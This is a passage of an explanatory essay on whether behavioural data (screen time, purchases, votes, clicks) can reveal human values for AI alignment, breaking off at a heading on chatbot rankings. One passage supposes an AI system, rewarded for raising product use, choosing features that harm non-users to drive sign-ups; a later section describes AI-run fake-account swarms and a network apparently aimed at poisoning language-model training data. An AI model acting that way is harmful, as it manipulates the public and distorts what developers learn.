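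In 2020, Allcott and colleagues recruited about 2,000 American adults through Facebook and Instagram adverts. All of them installed a program that recorded their time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. A randomly chosen group could also use it to set a daily time limit for each app. A new limit took effect the next day, and in most cases the person couldn't override it on the spot. In the terms of Kleinberg and colleagues' model, the deliberate self could now end a session before the impulsive self lost interest.

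Nobody paid participants to set limits, but 78% of those who had the option set limits that restricted their use, and kept them into the final weeks. Their use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. On average, participants were willing to give up $4.20 to have the limit-setting feature for three weeks.

The researchers separately paid a random group $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day. It was still 19 minutes a day lower than it would have been in the three weeks after the payments stopped, and 12 minutes lower in the three weeks after that. This suggests that using an app is partly a habit, so using it less now makes it easier to use it less later.

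Allcott and colleagues combined the two results to estimate how much of people's use comes from self-control problems, meaning use beyond what they would have chosen in advance. Limits cut use by 22 minutes a day at first. Lower use then weakens the habit, which increases the reduction to 48 minutes a day in the long run, or 31% of all use. More than half of the 48 minutes is a projection that relies on assumptions such as habits fading at a steady rate. Most of the alternative assumptions the researchers tried gave a larger figure.

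The 31% estimate calls for caution. The participants had volunteered for a study of their phone use, although weighting them to resemble American adults raised the estimate. The surveys guided people through setting limits that matched their ideal use, and without this guidance fewer would probably have set any. The experiment took place early in the pandemic, before short videos became as popular as they are now. *Digital addiction* (2026), a later summary by the same researchers, says that short videos may be among the most engaging features of social media, so the share could be different today.

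Even so, the experiment disproves the strong claim that time spent is an accurate record of what people want, because people gave up money to spend less of it. This evidence doesn't depend on people's descriptions of themselves, which may be flattering. It also answers some of the doubt about favouring the deliberate self, since many users did so when they had the choice. But engagement reflects a good deal besides impulse. By the same estimate, about 69% of use would remain if people had perfect self-control. In the survey before the experiment, about 42% of participants didn't want to change how long they spent on their phones. The researchers also point out that people can overuse something and still get a great deal of value from it.

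The experiment is less informative about well-being. The payments improved an overall index of well-being by 0.09 standard deviations, mostly because people could concentrate better, and had no clear effect on happiness, anxiety or depression. Allcott and colleagues also found that people underestimated their future use by about 4%, so they may sometimes open an app they would be better off avoiding. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, users avoid such apps because they foresee how much time they will waste.

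Taking 31% off everyone's figures wouldn't correct for impulse, because self-control problems accounted for less than ten minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. The experiment measured minutes on each app, so it doesn't show which posts or videos people would have skipped. Because people differ so much in self-control, and content probably differs in how hard it is to put down, a list of topics ranked by time spent will favour whatever is hardest to put down and give the most weight to the people who most wish they could stop. Without these differences, the list would still be in the right order.

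## Do purchases and product use show what people want as citizens?

People usually think harder about spending money than about scrolling, so impulse should distort purchases less than clicks. But to learn from what people consume, an analyst needs an accurate record of it, which social media doesn't provide.

### Tweeted food and eaten food

In *Biased Bytes*, Gligorić, Đorđević and West (2022) compared two sets of food photos taken in Switzerland between 2017 and 2020. One set had 3,692 images from Twitter. The other had 24,120 images from MyFoodRepo, an app whose users, mostly volunteers in a research project, were supposed to photograph everything they ate.

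Twitter gave a rough idea of which foods were common. The rank correlation between Twitter and the app was 0.49 across 155 types of food. But cake was 12 times as common on Twitter as in the app, and burgers ten times. Bread was 2.5 times as common in the app as on Twitter, and butter 5.5 times.

The researchers also compared dishes of the same type. They showed online workers 12,000 pairs of photos, such as a tweeted pizza next to one from the app. The workers picked the tweeted dish as tastier in 62% of pairs and higher in calories in 58%. They picked it as healthier in only 46%, and as more likely to have been eaten at home in 38%. The exception was vegetables, which looked healthier on Twitter.

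The app isn't a perfect record either. People who volunteer to track their meals probably care about their diet, and may forget to photograph a late-night burger. Gligorić and colleagues point out that when two sources differ, at least one must be wrong by at least half the difference. They think the Twitter data is more likely to be that far off, because the project reminded the app's users to record everything, whereas people tweet the meals that look good.

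### What a receipt leaves out

A supermarket's sales records show only what people chose at the day's prices, with the money they had, from what the shop had in stock.

Suppose Nadia and Tom care equally about hens. Each buys a dozen eggs a week and would spend up to 1% of the money they have left after rent and bills to get cage-free eggs. Nadia has $300 left each week, so her limit is $3. Tom has $100 left, so his limit is $1.

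| Extra cost of a dozen cage-free eggs | Nadia buys | Tom buys |
|---|---|---|
| $0.90 | Cage-free | Cage-free |
| $1.37 | Cage-free | Caged |
| $3.50 | Caged | Caged |

The average price difference in California in 2018 was $1.37. An analyst who saw only that year's receipts would conclude that Nadia cares about hens and Tom doesn't. An analyst who also knew their incomes and what they bought at several prices could work out that they have the same values, but shops rarely know what their customers earn.

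What people buy also depends on what shops stock. *Animal Welfare Ballot Initiatives and the Vote-Buy Gap* (Vukina, Oh and Moschini, 2025) used Californian sales data that originally covered 3,519 shops, 1,524 of which sold only conventional eggs. Anyone who bought eggs there would have bought caged ones, however much they cared about hens. Other shoppers pick up the same carton every week out of habit, or wrongly believe their usual eggs are cage-free.

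### Voting for one egg and buying another

In 2008, Californians voted to ban small cages for laying hens. Ten years later they passed Proposition 12, which banned the sale of eggs from hens kept in any kind of cage. Most of the eggs they were buying at the time came from caged hens.

The agricultural economist Jayson Lusk's *Why don't people vote like they shop?* gives the figures for the first vote. UC Law SF (2018) records the result of the second. Vukina and colleagues calculated the market share for that year, and also describe an older case from Michigan, where voters approved refundable deposits on drinks containers.

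| Ballot | Voted yes | Share of purchases that were already of the required kind |
|---|---|---|
| Michigan, 1976 (returnable containers) | 64% | Under 15% for beer, under 25% for soft drinks |
| California, 2008 (no small cages) | 63% | 5–10% |
| California, 2018 (cage-free eggs) | 63% | 15% |

Massachusetts voters approved a similar farm animal law in 2016, with 78% in favour, according to Ballotpedia's *Massachusetts Question 3, Minimum Size Requirements for Farm Animal Containment (2016)*.

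Economists call this the vote-buy gap. Voting is an action, and these votes changed the law, so the gap isn't just the usual difference between what people say and what they do.

The comparison is imperfect because Proposition 12 also covered pigs and calves, and some people may have voted for it mainly for their sake. Some voters, such as vegans, also don't buy eggs, but they are too few to explain a gap of 47 percentage points. WATTAgNet's *Do voters know the increased cost of cage-free eggs?* cites industry research showing that 94% of American households buy eggs.

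*An experiment on the vote-buy gap with application to cage-free eggs* (Paul, Lusk and colleagues, 2019) removed the problem by observing the same people as shoppers and as voters. The experiment used real food and real money. Participants chose between a cheap cookie made with eggs from caged hens, a more expensive one made with cage-free eggs, a snack without animal products, and buying nothing. They then voted, in groups of about five or about 50, on whether to ban the cheap cookie for everyone in their group. If the ban passed, they chose again from the remaining options.

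In the basic version of the experiment, about 80% of the people who had chosen a snack with caged eggs voted to ban it. Some may have wanted to look good to the researchers, but that can't fully explain the gap, since Californians voted by secret ballot.

### Three explanations for the gap

Shoppers' ignorance of what they are buying explains at most part of the gap between votes and purchases. Information does have some effect. Lusk (2010), in *The effect of proposition 2 on the demand for eggs in California*, found that demand for cage-free and organic eggs in San Francisco and Oakland rose in the months before the 2008 vote, and in response to articles about it. But in the cookie experiment, some participants were told clearly which eggs were in which cookie, and the share who voted for the ban was still 15 to 20 percentage points higher than the share of purchased snacks made with cage-free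 eggs, according to Lusk in *Why don't we vote like we shop?*.

Another explanation is free riding, which means leaving others to pay for something that everyone benefits from. Vukina and colleagues built a model of this. Each person loses some amount *λ* for every carton of caged eggs that anybody buys, because what bothers them is the hens' suffering, whoever eats the eggs. If *N* other people buy caged eggs, then a person will:

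- **buy cage-free eggs** if *λ* is greater than the extra cost of a carton
- **vote for a ban** if *λ* × (1 + *N*) is greater than the extra cost of a carton.

Tom's *λ* is $1, so he won't pay an extra $1.37 for a cage-free carton. A ban would cost him the same $1.37, but it would also change everyone else's carton. If one other person buys caged eggs, the ban is worth $2 to him and he should vote for it. With 1,000 other buyers, anyone who would pay more than about a seventh of a cent per carton should vote for the ban. Tom can therefore buy caged eggs and vote to ban them without contradicting himself or changing his mind.

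The evidence for this model is mixed. Across 18,837 Californian voting precincts, Vukina and colleagues found a wider gap where cage-free eggs cost more relative to caged ones. They found a narrower gap where more voters had registered with right-leaning parties, and they assumed these voters cared less about hens. Both results fit the model, but almost any theory would predict that a higher price discourages people from buying cage-free eggs, and the effect of price on the gap was small. The model also predicts a wider gap in larger groups, which the researchers couldn't test because every precinct voted on the same statewide law.

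The cookie experiment could test the free-riding explanation, and it found a wider gap in the small groups, the opposite of what free riding predicts. This result still counts against the explanation, but less than it seems to, because the gap in the model is proportional to *N*/(1 + *N*), so most of the effect is already present in a small group. If 60% of each group bought the caged-egg cookie, the gap in a group of 50 should be only about 30% wider than in a group of five.

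The third explanation is that voters ignore the cost. One person's vote almost never decides an election, so people can vote for whatever makes them feel virtuous without expecting it to change what they pay. This also predicts more support for a ban in larger groups, where each vote is less likely to decide the result, and the experiment found no sign of that. However, between 22% and 43% of the people who had bought a cookie bought nothing after the ban, when only the more expensive ones were left. Some of them may not have thought about the price when they voted. Others may have preferred to go without a cookie if it meant nobody ate the cheap ones.

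California's second vote is better evidence that voters accept the cost. The first law took effect in 2015, and Vukina and colleagues cite an estimate that it made eggs about 22% more expensive on average from 2014 to 2016. In 2018, after paying these higher prices, Californians approved a stricter law by almost the same margin, though they may not have known that the first law had caused the increase.

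Lusk concludes that researchers still can't say why the gap exists, and that people may have different preferences as shoppers and as citizens. The explanation affects what we can infer about values from purchases. If shoppers are uninformed or free riding, sales figures understate how much they care about hens. If voters ignore the cost, votes overstate it, and sales figures may be closer to what people would accept once they had to pay. The evidence seems to slightly favour some mixture of uninformed shoppers and free riding.

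### Students who would pay to lose TikTok

Shoppers can at least buy the kind of eggs they would like the law to require, but with social media, people may want something that no individual can choose. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) studied this with more than 1,000 American college students.

The researchers first asked students how much money they would need to deactivate TikTok or Instagram for four weeks while everybody else kept using it. To encourage honest answers, they told students that an offer would later be drawn at random, and that a student would get it only if it was at least as high as the amount they had asked for. Students who asked for too much could therefore miss an offer they would have accepted, while those who asked for too little could have to deactivate for less money than they wanted.

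They then asked what this amount would be if the other participating students at the university were also being asked to deactivate. Finally, they asked what students would pay, or need to be paid, for all the participants at their university, including themselves, to deactivate together. The figures below come from a later summary, *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026).

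| | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Average payment users wanted for leaving alone | $55 | $47 |
| Average payment users wanted when others were also asked to leave | $39 | $37 |
| Average amount users would pay for everyone to leave | $24 | $6 |
| Users who would pay for everyone to leave | 60% | 46% |
| Users who would prefer a world without the platform | 33% | 57% |
| All participants who would prefer a world without it | 57% | 58% |

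Students who didn't use the platforms wanted them gone even more. Among non-users, 83% would pay for everyone to leave TikTok and 56% would pay for everyone to leave Instagram.

Only 5% of the students would prefer a world without map apps, so they weren't simply hostile to technology companies or phones. Among users who wished Instagram didn't exist, 76% said they still used it mainly because they feared missing out. For TikTok the figure was 40%.

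The dollar figures warrant caution. The mass deactivation would go ahead only if the researchers recruited two-thirds of the students at a university. The 2023 version of *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* reports that participants put the chance of this at about 45% for Instagram, though those who thought it more likely were willing to pay more. The TikTok results are also inconsistent, since 60% of its users would pay for everyone to leave for four weeks but only 33% would prefer a world without it. Perhaps many wanted a month's break from TikTok rather than its abolition. College students may also worry more about missing out than older people do.

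### A choice nobody can make alone

A record of who uses TikTok can't show that students would prefer a campus without it, because that was never one of their options. If we set the value of four weeks without TikTok on campus at $0 for the average user, then using it along with everyone else is worth −$24, and quitting alone is worth $55 less, or −$79. The average user can choose only between the last two, and so keeps using it.

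Another student might love TikTok and would want $55 to quit alone and $24 to accept its disappearance from campus. Both students open the app every day, and both would turn down $50 to quit alone. One would pay to get rid of TikTok and the other would pay to keep it, but neither their use nor the price at which they would quit shows this difference.

This is a different problem from a lack of self-control. Someone who only struggled to put the phone down would welcome a way to quit on their own, and shouldn't need to be paid $55 to accept it. Bursztyn and colleagues show that people can end up in this position even if they are perfectly rational and know what they are doing.

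The same may be true of other products. In a separate survey for the 2023 version, 44% of people who had bought luxury brands such as Gucci or Rolex for themselves said they would prefer a world without such brands. Among iPhone owners, 91% said they would prefer Apple to release a new model every other year instead of every year. These answers are weaker evidence because no money depended on them, but they suggest that sales of status goods do not reliably show whether buyers are glad the goods exist.

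An individual choice generally shows which option someone prefers *given what everyone else is doing*. A preference about a rule is a preference about what everyone should do, including oneself. The two can conflict when people care about the total effect of everyone's choices, as with hens, or when other people's choices put people who abstain at a disadvantage, as with Instagram. They usually agree when a product affects only its buyer, as with a brand of toothpaste.

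### What an AI system would learn from consumption data

A model trained on Californian egg sales from 2018 would learn that about 85% of the eggs people bought came from caged hens. This is useful for an AI system that orders stock for a supermarket or does someone's weekly shop. But if a state legislator's staff asked the same model how Californians think farmers should treat hens, it would probably underestimate support for a cage ban by a wide margin. Training it on more receipts would improve its sales forecasts but wouldn't correct this error, because each receipt records only which eggs one person chose to buy. The interests that Facebook assigns to its users have the same limitation.

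Developers could instead look for traces of people choosing rules, such as votes and petitions. These are much rarer than purchases, and they exist only for questions that somebody has put to the public. Because ballots are secret, votes show only the views of a precinct as a whole, so a chatbot can't use them to learn what its user thinks.

The risk is greater when a developer rewards an AI system for increasing use of a product. Bursztyn and colleagues point out that a company can raise demand by making life worse for people who don't use its product, citing TikTok, which hides video comments from people without an account. An AI system that chose features or notifications by their effect on use could find the same method. Its score would go up as more people joined to avoid being left out, even if most of them would have paid to make the product disappear.

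## Could perfect behavioural data settle what people value, or what an AI should do?

Most of the problems so far have been with the data. Posts are ambiguous, some people are missing from the data, and a receipt doesn't show what the buyer could afford. Even if a company had a flawless record of everything everyone did, it would still have to infer what people value from what they do, and then work out from those values how an AI system should behave.

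### A goal and a way of pursuing it

Leo, an invented example, watches videos for three hours every night. To explain this, an analyst needs a goal, meaning how good or bad each outcome is for Leo, and a way of pursuing it, which includes his reasoning, habits and mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, call the goal a reward function and the way of pursuing it a planner:

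**planner(reward function) = behaviour**

The analyst sees only the right-hand side. This is like trying to identify two numbers knowing only that their product is 12. They could be 3 and 4, or −3 and −4.

Suppose Leo has three free hours before bed, and all that matters is how many of them he spends on videos.

| Leo's goal | How he pursues it | Predicted hours | What would help him |
|---|---|---|---|
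| Each hour of video is worth +1 | Picks the best option | 3 | Better recommendations |
| Each hour of video is worth −1 | Picks the worst option | 3 | A way to stop |
| Video is worth 0 | Repeats what he did yesterday | 3 | Neither |

All three accounts fit the record perfectly, and more data wouldn't show which is correct. If Leo turns off a video when his sister phones, we can extend the first account by assuming he values her calls more than videos, and the second by assuming he values her calls less and has picked the worst option again.

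Armstrong and Mindermann prove that any behaviour is compatible with any goal. Their one-line proof is that there is always a possible planner that ignores the goal and produces the behaviour anyway. The result holds even if the analyst knows what the person would do in every possible situation, including ones that never happen, which is more than a perfect record of their behaviour would show.

Acting on the wrong account can do harm. Leo loses three points if he wants to watch and the system blocks his videos, or if he wants to stop and the system keeps him watching. With a compromise of an hour and a half, he loses 1.5 points either way. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a general result of this kind, that if the goal could be anything, no system can guarantee a loss below half of the worst possible loss.

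### Why the simplest account doesn't settle it

When two theories fit the evidence equally well, scientists often prefer the simpler one, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that writes out both the goal and the planner. To turn the first account of Leo into the second, a programmer only has to add two minus signs, one to the goal and one to the planner. The two programs are therefore almost the same length, so preferring the simpler one can't reliably distinguish what a person wants from its exact opposite.

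Some useless accounts are also very short. One is that Leo wants nothing and just does what he does. Another is that his only goal is to do exactly what he does. Either program is little more than a description of his behaviour, whereas a sensible account must also specify which of his acts are mistakes and how bad they are. Armstrong and Mindermann mention an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. The effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine, and a full account of human error would need to include such details. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the sensible account is probably longer than the useless ones.

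This conclusion is a conjecture and the weakest part of their argument. A detailed account of someone's goals and biases might also be the shortest way to generate everything they do. The useless accounts would then be no shorter, because they have to generate the same behaviour. But the argument about minus signs would still hold.

Opposite goals can also lead two sensible people to do the same thing, so the ambiguity doesn't depend on implausible explanations such as Leo being brilliant at getting the opposite of what he wants. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a hand that only one unlikely pair of cards can beat. Bob bets confidently, and she calls his bet. She may want his money and think he probably doesn't have those cards, or she may want to flatter him by letting him win and have concluded from his confidence that he does.

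We could learn more by watching Alice play when she knows Bob's cards, but only if we assume that she isn't acting against her own goals in those games. People constantly make such assumptions, and often agree about what others want. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share beliefs about which goals are likely and what counts as a mistake, which they call normative assumptions, and that these beliefs can't come from observation alone.

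The experiment in which people gave up money for a tool to limit their time on apps also relies on an assumption about which behaviour shows what people want. The record of their behaviour fits two readings equally well. The more natural one is that they wanted the limit and the extra scrolling was a mistake, and the other is that they wanted the scrolling and the limit was a mistake.

### Adding assumptions about error

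One way forward is to make the assumptions explicit. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, describe the most common one in machine learning, Boltzmann rationality, which treats people as making random mistakes but usually choosing what is better for them:

**probability of an option ∝ exp(*β* × value of the option)**

*β* measures how consistently the person picks the better option. When *β* is zero they choose at random, and as *β* rises they make fewer mistakes. Suppose Leo now watches videos on six nights a week and goes to bed early on the seventh. The odds are six to one, so *β* times the difference in value between the two options equals the natural logarithm of 6, or about 1.79.

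| Assumed *β* | Value of videos minus value of an early night |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 1.79 |
| 0.5 | 3.58 |
| −1 | −1.79 |

Leo's choices fit every row equally well. Requiring *β* to be positive rules out the last row, so the analyst can say that he prefers videos, but that conclusion comes from the requirement, not the data. The analyst still can't tell whether Leo has a strong preference and is careless or has a weak preference and is consistent, which matters when weighing his wishes against someone else's.

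A bigger problem is that many human errors are systematic. If Leo picks up his phone on impulse six nights a week, the model will treat a regular mistake as a strong preference. The model with an impulsive and a deliberate self corrects for this error, but people make many others, and an analyst who leaves one out may infer the wrong preferences.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore suggest a more general assumption, resource rationality, which holds that people make reasonable use of limited time and mental effort. On this view, a habit is often a sensible way to avoid planning every evening from scratch. Under this assumption, decisions people have thought about for longer also carry more weight. Leo's decision to cancel his video subscription after a weekend of reflection would count for more than his pressing "next episode" at midnight.

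Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say only that this *may* avoid the problem Armstrong and Mindermann identified. Armstrong and Mindermann had already considered the idea and thought it would be extremely difficult to apply. They also objected that it assumes people's goals are roughly those of evolution, though a weaker version could probably avoid that assumption.

Resource rationality seems a much better assumption than purely random error. But it includes a judgement about which of a person's choices should count, and people disagree about that. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. An estimate of a population's values may therefore partly reflect the culture of whoever chose the assumptions.

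### Asking people

The obvious alternative is to ask Leo. In *The Linguistic Dead Zone of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial* (2024), the philosopher Travis LaCroix argues that an AI system can't be robustly aligned with people's values without linguistic communication. He doesn't think language is sufficient, though, since people who talk to each other still often disagree.

LaCroix's argument starts from the principal–agent problem in economics, which can arise whenever one party acts on behalf of another. LaCroix thinks the main cause is missing information rather than conflicting aims. Suppose a manager secretly picks a number, and both she and her assistant win a prize if he guesses it. They want the same thing, but he will probably guess wrong. Conversely, in the standard economic model, a manager who knows everything her assistant knows can write a contract that makes him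 do what she wants, even if his aims are different.

The claim about contracts assumes that someone can enforce them, and LaCroix accepts that the model may not fit the real world. An AI system with different aims might not keep to any contract. The guessing game is more convincing. It shows that even a perfectly well-intentioned system needs a way to find out what people want.

LaCroix then argues that behaviour transmits this information badly, because many goals could explain the same act. Language is far more precise, since people can combine words to say something new. Leo could say that he enjoys the videos until about ten and then is just putting off going to bed, except on Fridays, when he watches with a friend. Working this out by observation would take weeks, if it were possible at all. People's values can change during that time, and in an emergency there may be no time to observe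 anyone.

This makes a good case for LaCroix's weaker fallback claim, that language is extremely useful. It is harder to show that language is strictly necessary, especially for simple tasks, where he agrees that simpler signals may be enough. He also doubts that language models understand what people tell them, though he says a merely functional understanding could be enough for some of these problems. A chatbot can now ask Leo why he watches and adjust to the answer, so this doubt looks dated.

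Asking people what they value doesn't completely avoid the problem Armstrong and Mindermann identified, because answering is also behaviour. If Leo says he wishes he watched less, we have to assume he means it. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that the order of the questions can change what people say they value. Still, assuming that people usually mean roughly what they say is much less controversial than a detailed theory of which clicks are mistakes.

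An answer can also include reasons. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) defines values as "criteria, used in choice, which are not merely instrumental". By this definition, Leo may value the time with his friend on Fridays and watch the video just as an excuse for it, but a viewing log would show only the video.

### Copying what people do

Even if we knew exactly what everyone valued, it wouldn't follow that an AI system should act on it. Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2018) base their case in *Mimetic vs Anchored Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence* on the principle that no valid argument leads from purely factual premises to a conclusion about what anyone ought to do. In their example, "Few people tell the truth; therefore, not telling the truth is ethical," the conclusion doesn't follow even if the premise is true.

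Alignment is *mimetic* when a machine imitates what people do or say, and *anchored* when its designers tie its behaviour to values worth having for their own sake, such as honesty or fairness. A mimetic machine would be as honest as the average person, whereas one anchored to honesty would be honest even where most people aren't.

Kim, Donaldson and Hooker give two examples of machines imitating people. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from the people who tweeted at it and was soon repeating racist and misogynistic abuse, so the company shut it down. A robotic wheelchair successfully learned from pedestrians to keep to the right, but on a crowded New York street it might have learned to jostle. The wheelchair behaved well because its designers had chosen well-behaved people for it to copy, which means they had already decided what good behaviour was.

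Kim, Donaldson and Hooker accept that the argument for imitation would be valid if it included the premise that machines ought to have our values, but they reject that premise. Most people cheat a little, and a machine that copied this would do harm. People also don't want to have all the values they see in others.

The point about cheating is a stronger objection to copying what people do than to copying what they value. Someone who pads an expenses claim may sincerely believe that cheating is wrong, and a good estimate of their values would include that belief. But a majority's sincere values can also be wrong, and perfect data on those values wouldn't make them right. Kim, Donaldson and Hooker mention Pennsylvania's constitutional convention of 1838, which voted by 77 to 45 to deny black men the vote.

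Behavioural data still has a role in anchored alignment. One of its proposed principles is that your reasons for an act must still make sense if everyone with those reasons acted the same way. Someone who steals a watch because he wants it and can get away with it fails this test. If everyone with those reasons stole, the shop would improve its security and he would no longer get away with it.

In some places, drivers join a busy road without waiting for a gap, and other drivers expect this and make room. Joining this way passes the test there, but it might fail where nobody makes room. A self-driving car could learn from traffic data which kind of place it is in, but its designers would still have to supply the principle.

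### Whose principles?

Anchoring is difficult because somebody has to choose the anchor. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), Iason Gabriel, a researcher at DeepMind, points out that the main Western moral theories all either have some strongly counterintuitive implications or leave a lot undecided. Even a developer who found the correct theory would have no reliable way to convince everyone else. Building it into a powerful technology would impose it on people who reasonably disagree, which Gabriel warns could become a form of domination. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) likewise concludes that people need to agree on the principles. Letting experts choose may not help much, since Kim, Donaldson and Hooker themselves cite evidence that professional ethicists' intuitions differ little from other people's.

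Developers therefore have no neutral alternative to popular values. Popular values also carry some democratic weight, because the public has to live with the results. Gabriel adds that shared moral beliefs help communities cooperate, and that following them would rule out many malicious uses of AI.

This is a good argument against developers who would substitute their own values, but it doesn't justify the vote of 1838. Gabriel looks for principles that people with different moralities could all accept for their own reasons, and suggests human rights as a candidate. He also warns against tying AI too closely to today's morality, since people in the past accepted serious injustices and we may be doing the same. It seems most defensible to give popular values a lot of weight, within limits that protect individuals from the majority, but no amount of data about the majority can determine where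 those limits should be.

### Four possible targets

"Doing what people want" can mean several different things, and Gabriel separates them. The table applies four of his targets to Leo. (He also considers following a person's literal instructions and following their intentions.)

| Target | What a system might do for Leo | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Revealed preferences: what his behaviour suggests he prefers | Suggest another video | His choices may be bad for him or for others |
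| Informed preferences: what he would want if he were rational and informed | Suggest stopping when he would, if he knew how tired he'd be | Someone has to decide how to correct his choices, and a well-informed person can still want to do harm |
| Interests: what is objectively good for him | Protect his sleep, even if he objects | What is good for him may be unfair to others |
| Values: what the system morally ought to do, according to a person or society | Leave the choice to him, but never trick him into staying | People disagree about which values, and who should choose them |

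Only revealed preferences can almost be inferred from behaviour alone, and Gabriel gives several reasons not to make them the target. People choose things that harm them, sometimes because of addiction. Some want to control how others live, or to see them fail. People also adapt to bad circumstances. For example, a woman who has never seen anyone like her promoted may stop applying, and a perfect record of her career would suggest that she isn't ambitious. And because behavioural data cover only situations people have faced, they offer little guidance for rare ones such as emergencies.

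*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) reports an emerging consensus that revealed preferences aren't enough. Many researchers still rely on preferences of some kind. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Ahmed, Birhane and colleagues (2026) reviewed 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most didn't define values and relied heavily on preferences instead.

### Why preferences may be the wrong target

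Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object to using preferences of any kind, including stated ones. A preference doesn't include the reason behind it, and without the reason it is hard to predict what the person would want when the options change. In their account, people evaluate the options in several ways, such as how healthy, fair or beautiful each one is. They then weigh these evaluations against each other if they can, and finally make a decision, which is the only part of this process that a behavioural record contains.

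Sometimes people can't weigh their evaluations against each other. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues imagine someone who can stay in a democracy at severe risk of poverty, or move to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. The person may have no preference between the two without regarding them as equally good. But they have to live in one of them, and an analyst would record that country as the one they preferred.

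Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that developers align each AI system with standards suited to its role, which the people affected should negotiate and agree on. For example, an AI tax adviser should refuse to hide a client's income, even if the client wants it to. Under this approach, different systems can follow different standards, and nobody has to add up the preferences of all humanity.

The proposal seems right about the tax adviser, whose role already has fairly clear rules. It is less helpful for a general-purpose chatbot, because people disagree about what a good assistant does. Li (2026) also points out in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* that the quality of negotiation may depend on a society's existing institutions, and that negotiation could make inequalities worse. Well-organised groups would probably have more say than people who work nights. Behavioural data could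 at least show the negotiators how a proposed standard affects people who aren't taking part.

### A purchase is not a vote

Inferring values from behaviour also raises the issue of consent. Voters know what they are being asked and that their answers will help decide it. They can think about it first, ask others or abstain. Someone buying eggs hasn't agreed to help decide anything. California voters approved a ban on cages in 2018, but it would have lost heavily if egg purchases had been counted as votes.

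Gabriel says voting can make a decision legitimate as well as justified, because people have actively endorsed it. He thinks AI systems that make decisions on a national or international scale may need this kind of endorsement. Records of people's searches and purchases can't provide it, however accurate they are.

Agreeing to terms of service that let a company store and analyse your searches is different from agreeing that those searches should count as your opinion on how an AI system treats other people. Kim, Donaldson and Hooker describe a kind of implied consent among drivers, who accept local road customs when they drive. This is plausible because drivers know the customs and see them every day. But few people who search for a recipe know which AI systems will learn from the search, or what those systems will infer.

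A developer can still use behaviour as evidence, just as a city can count cyclists before building a cycle lane without asking each one to vote. The objection applies when a developer claims the data gives it a mandate, for example by saying the public has "chosen" how its chatbot should behave.

Surveys and the text that developers use to train language models raise the same issue to different degrees.

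| Source | Did people mean to express an opinion? | Did they know it would guide an AI system? | Does it include reasons? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searches and purchases | No | Rarely | No |
| Text used in training | Often, but to other readers | Rarely | Often |
| Existing surveys of values | Yes | No | Rarely |
| A survey about how AI should behave | Yes | Yes, if it says so | If it asks for them |
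| A vote on rules for AI | Yes | Yes | No |

People who answered the World Values Survey in the 1980s agreed to give researchers their opinions, but not to steer a chatbot. The objection is therefore weaker for surveys, and a new survey can largely avoid it by explaining how the answers will be used. Even then, the respondents are a sample that someone else selected, and nobody has authorised them to decide for everyone.

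Training text is much closer to purchases. A woman who described her divorce on a forum in 2009 was asking strangers for advice, not helping to decide how a machine would advise others. Her post may explain her reasons, so it is better evidence of her values than her shopping, but she didn't consent to this use of either. Since language models learn from enormous amounts of such text, a developer can't avoid the objection just by ignoring clicks and purchases.

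The argument against deriving what ought to be done from what people do also applies to survey results and statements of values, which Kim, Donaldson and Hooker count alongside behaviour as things a machine might imitate. Their example from Pennsylvania shows that even a fair vote with full consent can produce an unjust rule. Consent gives people a say in the rules they live under, but the men who lost the vote there in 1838 had no say in the decision.

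## Can the data be manipulated, and can the system change the people it measures?

Election officials check that nobody votes twice, but platforms make no comparable check on likes, posts or thumbs-up ratings, and one person can run a thousand accounts. People already have commercial and political reasons to fake popularity online, and they gain another if a company uses these records to guide its AI, because faking them could then change how the AI behaves.

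### Fake accounts

In 2016, Russia's Internet Research Agency ran a network of fake accounts on Twitter. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2026) notes that 1% of users saw 70% of the network's content, and that the network had no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. But fake accounts can distort an estimate of public values without persuading anyone, because the analyst counts them as people.

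Suppose 1,000 real people post once each, and 40% of them hold view A. Someone then adds 100 fake accounts that all favour A. An analyst who counts accounts will put support at 45%. If each fake account posts ten times, an analyst who counts posts will put it at 70%. Weighting by age can make this worse. If the fake accounts claim to belong to people over 65, who are underrepresented on X, the analyst will give their views extra weight to compensate.

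Older networks of fake accounts were often easy to detect because the accounts behaved too much alike. Schroeder and colleagues expect AI to remove this weakness. They describe "swarms" of AI-run accounts that keep a stable identity and memory, work towards a shared goal, vary what they write and adapt to people's reactions with little human oversight. One operator could run thousands of these accounts in many different communities, making a view seem to have support from people who otherwise agree on little.

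This is a forecast, and the paper doesn't measure the effect of any swarm. But some of what it describes has started. A pro-Kremlin network called Pravda has copied articles across hundreds of websites that few people visit. The network appears to be aimed mainly at the software that collects text for training language models, so its articles could influence a chatbot even if no human has read them.

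Every defence has a drawback. Platforms can look for groups of accounts that behave too similarly to be independent, but genuine campaigners also coordinate, so a strict detector would silence some of them. Platforms could instead require proof that each user is human. Schroeder and colleagues point out that millions of people online have no identity documents, that biometric checks threaten privacy, and that dissidents and whistleblowers rely on anonymity. They suggest letting people verify themselves and then post anonymously, though someone could still hijack a verified account. Platforms also have a financial reason not to search thoroughly, because fake accounts inflate the engagement figures that bring in revenue.

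### How many votes move a chatbot up the rankings

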